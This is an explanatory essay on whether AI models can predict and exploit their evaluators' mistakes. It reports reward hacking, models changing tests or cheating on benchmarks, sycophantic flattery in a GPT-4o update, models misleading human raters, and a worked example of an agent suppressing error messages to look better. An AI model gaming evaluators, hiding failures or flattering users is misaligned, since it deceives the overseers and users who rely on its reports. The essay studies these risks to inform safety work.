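# How well AI models can predict the people and systems that evaluate them

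## What does it mean for an AI model to predict its evaluator?

Approval prediction is the ability to forecast which of several possible outputs a given evaluator will approve. An evaluator scores an AI model's work. It can be a person who compares two answers, a second AI model that grades the first, or a program that checks whether code runs. Developers use these scores to train a model and to test it before release. But evaluators make mistakes, and some researchers in AI safety worry that a model that can predict those mistakes will come to produce work that earns approval without deserving it. They also expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable. Their worry rests on several separate claims, and telling them apart requires some understanding of how scores affect a model.

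### How a model learns from scores

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts out as a neural network that learns to continue text. In this first stage, called pretraining, developers give the network a vast collection of writing, most of it by people, and have it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). After a poor prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another, to make the token that actually came next more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody writes instructions for the task by hand; the network forms its own representations of the patterns in the data. The data include reviews, exam comments and forum arguments, so the network has been trained on many human judgments before anyone scores its own work.

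A pretrained model is still a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) prompts a pretrained model from Meta with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with an executive order, a gambling law and some facts about the 2009 calendar. A model that has been through the later stages answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

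Those later stages are called post-training. Developers first continue next-token training on examples of questions with good answers, which teaches the model the format. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning. The developers present a prompt, the model writes responses, and one or more reward signals rate them. An update then makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. This process gives the model no information about why a response scored well. The update reinforces whatever the well-rated responses had in common, whether or not the developers intended it.

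Scores now shape models more than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. Lambert estimates that post-training took only about 5% of the computing behind R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but he expects developers across the field to keep increasing the amount of computing they use for post-training.

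### Where the scores come from

Human raters are the oldest source. Typically a rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. People are too slow to judge every response in a long training run, so developers collect a stock of comparisons and train a reward model on them: a network that reads an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

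P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

When the scores are equal, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to about 73% when A leads by one point and about 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit raters' choices.

A reward model is thus deliberately built to predict approval. It is still an open question whether the model that writes the answers also learns to predict approval without being deliberately taught to. That model may also have two evaluators that disagree, the reward model and its raters, because the reward model copies the raters imperfectly. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

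Developers can replace human raters with an AI judge, a language model that they prompt or train to grade another model's output. *Cooper* (2025) describes using a judge that follows a list of written principles to cut the cost of human labelling. It also distinguishes reward models that grade only the final answer from those that grade each step of the reasoning. For mathematics and code, developers can also use an automated test that compares the answer with a known solution or checks its logic. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) notes that this method removes the need for a reward model but works only for tasks for which someone can supply a checker and labelled data.

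Commercial systems mix these sources, which can include a product's users. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things it tries to reward. In April 2025 it released an update to its GPT-4o model that added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the rollout had finished. Small trials before the launch had looked good because the users in them liked the model, so users had approved of a model that OpenAI did not want. OpenAI later said that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal and that user feedback had probably contributed to the shift, but it did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons.

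### When the evaluator is wrong

An evaluator error is a verdict that differs from the one the evaluator's designers would want if they had full information. A verdict that wrongly approves bad work is a false approval.

*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) reports a false summary among those that a widely used benchmark lists as faithful to their source. The summary states that Barcelona are six points clear, but the football article it summarizes reports that the manager is six games away from winning the title. The summary is fluent and has the right club and number in it. For the collection it comes from, the benchmark counts a summary as faithful only if every annotator gave it the top mark for consistency, so no annotator marked this one down.

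Zhang and colleagues suspected a general habit behind such cases. The official standard treats a summary as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported, but an annotator short of time or attention may judge by overall impression and pass a summary that is mostly right. To test this, the researchers had five AI judges rate each sentence separately, then checked whether the lowest sentence rating or the average better fitted the human label. The average fitted better for all five judges on two of four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

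They also pulled out the summaries labelled faithful in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. These made up 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the faithful summaries on the four benchmarks, and a manual check confirmed that between half and nine tenths of the flagged sentences were real errors. That check was limited, because it covered at most 25 summaries per benchmark and the researchers did it themselves. The 40% comes from a benchmark where more than half the sentences in a random sample were fragments or otherwise too unclear to label. The 14% is little evidence about raters, because that dataset assumes that its reference summaries are faithful. False approvals clearly happen, but their frequency depends a great deal on the task and the labelling scheme.

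The pattern of an evaluator's mistakes matters more for prediction than how often they occur. If an evaluator made mistakes at random, a model could not predict which answers it would misjudge. But annotators who judge an answer by the average accuracy of its sentences err predictably, and will probably pass an answer with one false sentence among five true ones.

Researchers can measure all this directly when an answer key exists. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) uses four quantities. To illustrate them, suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and a rater approves 55 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones.

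| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | share of answers that are right | 60% |
| Human approval | share that the rater accepts | 65% |
| Evaluation error rate | share on which the rater's verdict is mistaken | 15% |
| False positive rate | share of wrong answers that the rater accepts | 25% (10 of 40) |

If further training raises the evaluator's approval rate to 75% while the share of correct answers stays at 60%, the evaluator must be approving at least 15 wrong answers in every 100. A developer who sees only the approval rate would record an improvement.

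Most tasks have no answer key, so evaluator error is defined by what the designers would want with full information. Not every disagreement is an error. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes human feedback as "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous". Two raters who disagree about the tone of a letter, for example, may both be right by their own standards.

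### Predicting approval, and what is easily confused with it

To test approval prediction, a researcher chooses an evaluator and a task, shows the model several candidate outputs, asks which ones the evaluator will approve, and compares the model's predictions with the evaluator's actual choices. The skill is always relative to a particular evaluator, since a model could predict human raters well but a given reward model badly.

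A high score on such a test can also mislead. If the evaluator is competent, a model that knows which answers are right will forecast most verdicts correctly, even if it knows nothing about the evaluator. The most informative items are those where the evaluator approves a bad answer or rejects a good one. For example, a model is predicting the annotators if it recognises that the Barcelona sentence is false and still forecasts that they will pass it.

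Persuading an evaluator means changing what it believes or wants, which predicting it does not do. A bookmaker can set accurate odds on skating judges' marks without ever speaking to a judge, and a writer can persuade a reader whom they had badly misjudged.

A model can predict its evaluator without wanting the evaluator's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term reward-seeking for a model that represents its grader (the paper's word for the evaluator) and lets its behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition applies whether the model values approval for itself or as a means to some other end.

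Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. The term describes what a model does, regardless of what it believes about its evaluator. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can hack because of a narrow habit, such as always skipping the difficult tests in a coding task, without reasoning about the reward process. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may do its work properly because it believes that proper work will score well.

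It also helps to distinguish knowledge, application and disposition. Suppose a model's training text included *Averaging Bias*, and the model can report that annotators tend to pass summaries that are mostly right. That is knowledge of what evaluators like. Predicting whether these annotators will pass a new six-sentence summary with one wrong date requires applying that knowledge. The model has to notice the error, judge how likely a hurried reader is to see it, and weigh it against the other five sentences. It may fail at any of these steps even though it can state the general tendency.

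A model that correctly forecasts its evaluator's verdict may still not act on the forecast. It has a disposition to act on its forecasts only if they change what it writes. Højmark and colleagues make a related point about metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. They argue that a model can reason this way and then disregard what the grader prefers, and that it can also act on a belief about its grader that it never puts into words. Knowledge of the evaluator, the ability to apply that knowledge, and the disposition to act on forecasts therefore need separate tests. Questions about evaluators can reveal knowledge, and forecasts of verdicts on unseen outputs can show whether the model applies it. To test disposition, an experimenter has to change what the model believes about its evaluator and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

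### The argument in four premises

This worry dates back to at least 2022, when Saunders, Yeh and colleagues wrote in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model might learn answers that "look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed". In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra tied the worry to the growth of AI capabilities.

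1. Evaluators err, and some of their errors approve bad work. The question is how regular the errors are, since only a regular error can be foreseen, and whether AI judges are easier to read in this respect than people.

2. To exploit these errors, a model must be able to predict approval. Here one has to ask whether trial and error in training could produce the same exploits with no forecast anywhere in the process. If it could, a model that is bad at predicting its evaluator would offer no safety on that account.

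3. Skill at predicting approval rises with general capability and with situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is, how people train and test it, and who judges it. This is largely a matter for measurement: whether stronger models do forecast human verdicts better, and what knowledge of their own situation adds. It also matters whether forecasting approval is easier than doing the task well, because a model that finds good work easier has less to gain from the detour.

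4. The skill may rise faster than evaluators improve. The question concerns two rates of change, and evaluators are not standing still. In the experiments of Saunders and colleagues, people who had critiques from a model to hand found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people without them.

If all four premises hold, false approvals should become more common as models improve, and the scores would not show it. But the premises are only about ability. A model that could predict every mistake its evaluator makes would do no harm with those predictions if it never used them. The argument therefore also needs the claim that training on scores tends to produce models that act on their predictions.

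## Does exploiting an evaluator's mistakes require predicting the evaluator?

The argument's second premise is that a model can exploit an evaluator's mistakes only if it can predict approval. If that is true, developers could monitor this one skill for warning signs of exploitation. Cotra's essay describes a model that exploits its evaluators by predicting what they will approve of, but several later results show exploitation that doesn't require such prediction.

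### The training game

Cotra imagines a company that trains a single model, which she calls Alex, on many kinds of task, with human ratings as a main source of reward. She assumes that this training eventually enables Alex to do scientific research on its own, and that the company takes only the obvious safety measures. She argues that Alex would understand its own training at least as well as the engineers who run it. It would have read about machine learning, and it could learn from the ratings what people like and what they fail to notice. She compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

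She expects Alex to learn a strategy she calls "playing the training game". Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the people who score it, and knowingly disregards what they intended whenever that earns more reward. Like reward-seeking, this strategy is compatible with different motives.

The argument needs cases in which honesty lowers a model's reward. Some arise because evaluators are wrong about the facts. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have scored better by hiding or downplaying evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun. Evaluators also respond to manner, much as customers tip a charming barista more. And they underrate certain harms, especially those that are rare or spread thinly over many people. A model running a supply chain could make it more efficient day to day, which evaluators notice, but more fragile in a rare crisis,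 which they probably would not notice until the crisis came.

In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra considers an elaborate way of using better raters. Alex first talks to third-graders while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then talks to sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge, and so on, in the hope that it learns to always expect a better-informed judge. She thinks this would probably stop some kinds of deception but not all, because Alex would know that the company can't keep supplying better judges forever. It could always behave as if the best judges the company could plausibly employ were watching, and exploit only the mistakes that those judges would also make.

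She concludes from this that honesty can at best do as well as playing the training game, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could realise that dishonesty would get more reward.

One reader commented on the essay that many harmful aims would never raise reward. Evaluators disapprove of models that hurt people or try to disempower them, so training would consistently penalise such aims, and a model might develop a simple aversion to them early. The reader also thought training would put very little pressure on a model to value reward itself once it had reliable ways of doing what people want. Cotra replied that the pressure is continuous, because a model could do slightly better on almost any complex task by playing to a bias or hiding a flaw.

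The objection limits the argument by giving a reason to doubt that ratings would ever favour cruelty or revolt. But the worry about false approvals requires only the milder claim that ratings favour flattery and concealed flaws, which the objection does not affect. Cotra says this milder behaviour would not be a catastrophe, since employees and advertisers do the same. She fears that the strategy behind it would lead to far worse actions once people had less control over the model.

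### Errors that training finds by itself

Cotra's Alex acts knowingly, but training doesn't require this. If a reward model slightly overrates long answers, the updates will gradually lead the model being trained to write longer answers, even if it never represents the reward model or knows that one exists.

Older systems routinely exploited mistakes in how they were scored. Wen and colleagues list several cases in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). A boat in a video game learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly because hits scored points. A model trained to score well on an automatic measure of summary quality wrote summaries that people could barely read. The boat probably didn't need any insight into the people who designed the score to learn to circle.

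Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a more general result about evaluators who see only part of what a model did. Many assistants now search the web or run commands out of the user's sight, so evaluators are often in this position. In the researchers' mathematical model, a full course of events s has a true value G(s), but the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file. From o the evaluator forms a belief B(s | o), which gives the probability of each course of events that might lie behind the log. The evaluator then values the log at the average

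V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s),

where the sum runs over all of those possibilities. When the evaluator compares two logs, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice, with V in the place of the scores.

Standard training does not account for the difference between what happened and what the evaluator saw. Lang and colleagues show that if there are unlimited comparisons and the same events always produce the same log, the best-scoring policy (the rule by which a model chooses its actions) is the one with the highest average V. Training therefore favours the policy that the evaluator believes has done the most good, regardless of what it actually did.

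A simplified version of one of their examples, with invented numbers, shows how the two can differ. An agent has to install a program, and its attempts succeed half the time. A success is worth 3 points, a failure that appears in the log is worth −1, and not trying is worth 0. The agent can also suppress error messages. A failure without messages is worth −2, because nobody knows there is something to repair. When the log is silent, the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent never tried and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. The evaluator therefore values a silent log at 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.2.

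| Policy | True average value | Average value in the evaluator's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Install and report errors | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Install and suppress errors | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Do not try | 0 | −0.2 |

Training on this evaluator's choices would favour suppressing errors, even though reporting them is better. An evaluator who put the chance of a hidden failure above 50% would value a silent log less than an error message, which would remove the incentive to suppress errors. When Lang and colleagues simulated their version of this task, the agent's behaviour switched exactly at the theoretical threshold.

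An evaluator who is too suspicious can also distort the agent's behavior. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the evaluator wrongly assumes that a silent log means idleness, which leads the agent to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. They call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up real value to correct an underestimate. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next. The opposite failure is deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. They prove that if the best-scoring policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not score the best, then the best-scoring policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the truly best one.

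The word "deceptive" here describes an effect on the evaluator, without implying anything about what the model knows. In one set of experiments, researchers found the best-scoring policy by value iteration, a procedure that uses rewards to calculate the best action in each situation. The evaluator's mistaken beliefs had already shaped those rewards, so the procedure exploited the mistakes without any representation of the evaluator.

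Only the developer benefited from predicting the evaluator. When the researchers built a correct description of the evaluator's beliefs into the step that learns the rewards, training reached the truly best policy in three of four cases where the standard method had failed, although they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth case the agent still hid its errors, because the evaluator's choices were consistent with more than one set of values and the right one could not be identified from them. These are tiny simulated tasks with a single evaluator who errs according to a formula, and the theorem describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may never reach. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that exploiting an evaluator's mistakes requires predicting the evaluator, and here a procedure with no model of its evaluator exploited those mistakes.

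### What a forecast adds

Trial and error can reinforce only what a model has tried. Suppose that a model can exploit a certain error only by making six unusual choices in a row, and that it makes each of them 1% of the time. It would make all six about once in a trillion attempts, so there is roughly one chance in a thousand that it would do so during a training run of a billion attempts. A model that can work out that the evaluator would approve the result could make all six choices deliberately on its first attempt.

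Predicting the evaluator also helps when the evaluator changes. If a developer replaces raters who like long answers with raters who prefer short ones, a model that can predict its raters' preferences can switch as soon as it learns who is scoring. A model that has only learned a habit of writing long answers will keep doing so until training on the new scores changes the habit.

For this reason Cotra suspects that more varied training could backfire. Variety has some benefit, since a model that is unsure who will score it may be more careful. But a model can do well on a narrow set of tasks with memorised rules, and a developer might be able to set up the tasks so that the rule "be honest" always earns the most. When the tasks are very varied, no short list of rules covers every case. A model would then do better by working out in each new episode how to get the most reward, and this advantage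 grows with the share of unfamiliar situations. If she is right, a developer who varies the training to remove blind habits may end up selecting for models that predict what will be rewarded.

The two processes can also strengthen each other. When a model tries an exploit and it succeeds, the training update reinforces whatever led the model to try it, which could be reasoning about the evaluator. A prediction about the evaluator can therefore lead to the first success, and training then makes the exploit a habit. This is still a conjecture. In the most direct test so far, researchers taught a model its reward model's biases and observed what it did with them.

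There is plenty of evidence that models exploit mistakes in automated tests, but it does not distinguish exploiting an evaluator's mistakes from predicting the evaluator. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected recent cases in a 2025 page on cheating in AI evaluations. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, saw models raise their scores by changing the tests or finding the answers used to check their work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, on which a good score indicates cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

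One would expect that last finding if exploitation depended on a skill that grows with capability. But NIST also notes that models may have had the chance to learn such strategies in training, and the more capable models may have had more training on tasks of this kind. A model that can open the file containing a test can read what will pass, which is much easier than predicting what a person will overlook.

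### When it pays to give up the right answer

Whether it acts from foresight or from habit, a model that departs from the right answer takes a risk, because the evaluator may have judged that task correctly. Let e be the share of tasks that the evaluator misjudges, which here means that it would reject the right answer and approve a wrong one. Let r be the share of those tasks that the model spots, and let f be the share of correctly judged tasks that the model wrongly takes for errors. The model gives the right answer except where it expects a misjudgment, and there it gives the wrong answer that it expects to pass. Compared with a model that always gives the right answer, it gains an approval on a share e × r of tasks and loses one on a share (1 − e) × f. Departing therefore pays when

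e × r > (1 − e) × f.

Suppose an evaluator misjudges 10 of 100 tasks. An honest model earns 90 approvals. A model that spots half of the 10 errors and misreads 2% of the other 90 tasks gains 5 approvals and loses 1.8.

| e | r | f | Approvals gained | Approvals lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 5.0 | 1.8 | +3.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 1.9 | +0.6 |
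| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.96 | −0.96 |

The condition means that more than half of the errors the model thinks it sees must be real. This is hard to achieve with a good evaluator, because it judges far more tasks correctly than incorrectly. At e = 0.10, the evaluator judges nine tasks correctly for every one it misjudges, so r must be more than nine times f.

Cotra's condition for a tie corresponds to f = 0. If a model never mistakes a sound verdict for an error, it gains from every error it spots, so honesty can only tie when there are none to spot. If the model sometimes makes that mistake, honesty can earn strictly more than departing, even though the evaluator also makes mistakes. The lower rows of the table show that better raters can remove the advantage of departing. With r and f as in the first row, this happens once the evaluator misjudges fewer than about 3.8% of tasks. In practice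 r and f would probably change too, since the errors that careful raters still make may be harder to spot. A cautious model could also depart only when it was very sure, which would lower f but also reduce r somewhat. All three quantities may change as models and evaluators improve.

The calculation assumes that the model knows the right answer, that every verdict is a plain yes or no, and that the model picks the wrong answer the evaluator would pass, which is guaranteed only when there are two options. It also gives lost and gained approvals equal weight. If evaluators penalise bad answers so heavily that each failed departure from the right answer cancels out three gained approvals, the net gain in the first row of the table becomes a small loss (5.0 against 5.4).

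The condition also does not apply to some exploits. For example, a model that adds a little flattery to a correct answer has not given up anything that an accurate evaluator would have rewarded.

The inequality applies however a model "spots" errors, even if it does so through a habit that doesn't involve predicting the evaluator. For example, if raters tend to accept wrong answers in one subject, training may teach a model to give such answers whenever the subject comes up. The habit's r and f then depend on how well the subject identifies where the raters make errors. Trial and error can teach a model to exploit mistakes that follow such a simple cue. Exploiting a mistake is much more likely to require predicting the evaluator when the mistake depends on a combination of task features that rarely occurs in training.

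### Raters with three minutes

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with human raters. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories from a collection called QuALITY, and another to write short programs for a set of problems called APPS. On QuALITY, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers used two reward models for this task, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. On APPS, a program earned reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

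They then hired people to check 250 questions from each collection. The story raters had 3 minutes per answer and could consult the story. The program raters, students with experience in Python, had 10 minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training | Wrong answers approved | Mistaken verdicts overall | Change in total approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
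| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are thus percentage points, and they refer to the first and last rows. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. On APPS, the raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. On QuALITY, the trained model defended its wrong answers more consistently and invented more plausible evidence for them.

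Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend this work but came to doubt it. When they reran the QuALITY training with the original code and the general reward model, reward again rose and accuracy again fell slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered B to 88.5% of the questions.

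They found in the code that training cut off every story after 482 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, it classified about 86 to 88% of the questions as unanswerable. The reward model that acted as judge during training received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story.

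These faults removed the penalty for departing from the right answer. A model that cannot find the right answer loses nothing by arguing for a wrong one, and a judge that has not seen the story can reward only how convincing an argument sounds. Wen and colleagues told the re-examiners that the limited information was a deliberate and realistic part of the design, but their paper does not mention this limit and presents the training as a standard procedure.

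Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up for the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both the model and the judge, switched to a newer model that can read much longer texts, and had it argue before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, and reward rose with it.

They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the cut stories and the uninformed judge, but their follow-up does not quite support that. When they put both faults back and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Access to the story clearly matters for learning right answers, but the change of model or of answer format must also have helped stop the hacking. They did not run the experiment that would separate the effects of those two changes, partly because they lacked computing power.

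The re-examination covers one of the three settings and involves no new human raters. Wen and colleagues' finding that real people approved more wrong answers from the models they trained still holds. On QuALITY, however, that finding is now poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect, because a developer who wanted correct answers would not hide the stories. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they accept that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They question how strong the effect is when the feedback comes from annotators.

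The re-examination casts less doubt on the programming result. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, and a limit on program length may have favoured dense code that is hard to check, but the re-examiners did not retrain a model without these limits. Wen and colleagues also come closest to a claim about prediction in this experiment. Their raters wrote their own tests, which the model had never seen in training. Incorrect programs from the starting model typically failed the first of these tests, whereas the trained model could produce incorrect programs that passed all of them. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests that people write.

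A simpler explanation may be that programs written to pass simple tests tend to pass other simple tests, whoever writes them. The researchers had chosen the two easiest tests as the reward because a pilot study showed that raters mostly write a few simple tests. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could have the raters switch to large or unusual inputs, tell the model about the switch without retraining it, and see whether its programs change.

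## Can a more capable AI model fully simulate a weaker human evaluator?

A model that could run an exact copy of its evaluator could predict every verdict, including the mistaken ones. Experiments with investors, chess players and exam candidates suggest that simulating a less capable person this way would be hard even for a very capable system, and that knowing more than someone can make them harder to predict.

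### Whose verdict, on which day

How hard it is to predict "the evaluator" depends on whether that means a group or one person. If a pool of student raters like those Wen and colleagues hired judges a program with a bug in it, the easiest thing to predict is usually the share who will approve it. Predicting how the first-year students will judge it is harder, because the model also has to know how they differ from the others. To predict one student's verdict, the model needs information about that student, which a product that remembers its users might have. One student's verdict on one occasion is the hardest to predict, because it may depend on how tired she is or how bad the previous program was.

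Some of that last difficulty would remain for any predictor, because people contradict themselves. Suppose a rater judges the same programs again a month later and repeats her own verdict 80% of the time. A predictor that knows only her general habits can't then be right every time. The best accuracy it could reach, called the noise ceiling, depends on how her inconsistency is spread across the programs. At one extreme, she is firm about 60% of the programs and effectively tosses a coin over the rest. She then repeats herself on 60% + 20% = 80% of them, and the best predictor is also right 80% of the time. At the other extreme, she leans one way or the other on every program and follows her leaning with the same probability p each time. She then repeats herself with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 80% when p is about 0.887, so a predictor that always names the verdict she leans towards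 is right about 88.7% of the time. Her noise ceiling therefore lies between 80% and 89%.

A model that predicts 75% of her verdicts therefore does better than it seems to. It is only halfway from guessing (50%) to perfection (100%), but it has covered between 65% and 83% of the distance from guessing to the highest accuracy possible.

Combining several raters' verdicts raises the maximum accuracy a predictor can reach. If three raters share the same leanings, each follows them 88.7% of the time, and the majority decides, the best predictor is right about 96% of the time. Training also averages judgments, since a reward model fits the choices of many raters and each update combines many scores, so one rater's passing mood mostly cancels out. A model that exploits its evaluators during training therefore mainly needs to predict the average verdict of a group.

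### Why capability might be enough

If a human rater's judgment is a computation, a large enough network could in principle simulate it fully, just as a modern laptop can run the software of a 1980s games console exactly, bugs included. But the laptop works from a complete copy of the console's program, and nobody has such a copy of a rater. A model has to infer how the rater judges from her verdicts, and many different ways of judging would fit the same verdicts.

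A more capable model has a great deal of evidence about how less informed people think, because many of the people who wrote its pretraining text were mistaken about something. To continue a confused forum post accurately, the model has to reproduce the confusion, even if it has learned the facts elsewhere. Post-training works against this when it rewards correct answers. A model may therefore have learned a lot about how uninformed people think and still be bad at setting aside its own knowledge when it predicts them.

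### The curse of knowledge

People have trouble predicting the judgments of others who know less than they do. Economists had generally assumed that a better-informed person could do this by ignoring the extra information. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested that assumption. In the study, 51 business students read reports on eight companies with results up to 1979 and predicted each company's earnings per share for 1980. Other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 figure added. They had to guess the first group's average prediction, and they earned money for each guess within 10% of it.

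They should have ignored the extra figure, but their guesses drifted towards it. Camerer and colleagues describe the drift with a weight w:

guess = w × actual figure + (1 − w) × uninformed prediction.

A w of 0 means there is no bias, and a w of 1 means the guesser assumes that everyone knows the actual figure. In an invented example, the uninformed students predict $3.00 and the company earns $4.00. An informed student who guesses that they predicted $3.40 has a w of 0.4. The researchers call this bias the curse of knowledge, a term they credit to Robin Hogarth.

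One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.37 per share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The company mentioned in its report that an acquisition had lowered the 1979 figure by about 30 cents. To someone who knows the 1980 result, that remark explains the rise, and it seems obvious that any reader would have added the 30 cents back. But a reader who doesn't know the result has no particular reason to single out that remark.

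Neither the money nor practice removed the bias. Thirteen informed students who learned the correct answer after every guess did no better than 19 who did not. When groups of nine informed students traded assets that paid out the first group's average prediction, their bias was about half as large, perhaps because the less biased traders were slightly more active. Another 31 students guessed the first group's predictions without having seen the 1980 figures and showed no bias, so the informed students' bias came from knowing the figures rather than from a general difficulty in guessing what other students would predict.

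If AI models have a similar bias, they will overestimate their evaluators' ability to spot mistakes. Suppose that 80% of raters would approve a program with a hidden bug, but none would if they knew about it. A model that has detected the bug and has a w of 0.5 forecasts 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 80% = 40% approval, so it may not try the program. It would miss many of the errors it could exploit, so r (the share of the evaluator's errors that the model spots) would be low in the inequality for when it is advantageous to depart from the right answer.

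### Strong engines and ordinary chess players

Chess is a good test of whether something similar happens in machines, because programs have long been stronger than any human player and websites hold records of hundreds of millions of human games. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) sorted games from the website Lichess by the players' ratings into nine bands, from 1100 to 1900 (the site's average is about 1525). They then checked how often a program chose the move the person had played, using roughly 500,000 positions per band.

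Stockfish, the computer chess world champion at the time, matched between 33% and 41% of the players' moves. It searches through possible continuations, and websites usually weaken it for human opponents by limiting how far ahead it searches. The strongest versions of Stockfish predicted almost everyone's moves better than the weakened versions did, even those of fairly weak players. A weakened Stockfish makes mistakes, but mostly not the ones people make. Leela, a program whose neural network learns by playing itself, reached 46% at best, and its stronger versions did about equally well on players of every level.

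The researchers then trained networks of Leela's type on human games to predict the player's next move instead of the best move. They trained one network per rating band, on 12 million games each, and called the family Maia. Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. This equalled the highest accuracy of any Stockfish or Leela version. Maia's highest accuracy was almost 53%, and each network was most accurate for players close to the level it had trained on. Maia also predicted people's serious mistakes better than Leela did. Letting Maia search ahead before choosing a move made it 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

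*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that receives both players' ratings along with the position. The paper compared it with the older programs on a new set of games, with the players divided into three groups by strength. The table gives the percentage of human moves each program predicted.

| Program | Weakest group | Middle group | Strongest group | Average |
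|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (deepest search tested) | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| Leela (best version tested) | 40.5 | 44.5 | 48.7 | 44.5 |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 50.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 53.3 |

Maia-2's predictions are also more consistent across skill levels. The separate Maia networks might predict that players at one level find the right move, slightly better players miss it, and even better players find it. In a random sample of positions, the predicted probability of the right move rose steadily with skill in 27% of cases for Maia-2 and 1% for the separate networks.

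Maia predicts people better than Leela mainly because researchers trained it to predict human moves, so these results do not show that weaker systems are better at predicting people. Maia has the same kind of network as Leela, which becomes superhuman after 12 million games of self-play. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) claims to beat Maia at predicting the opening moves of intermediate players. It uses much simpler learning methods but encodes the advice that chess textbooks give such players, so the improvement would again come from knowledge about people.

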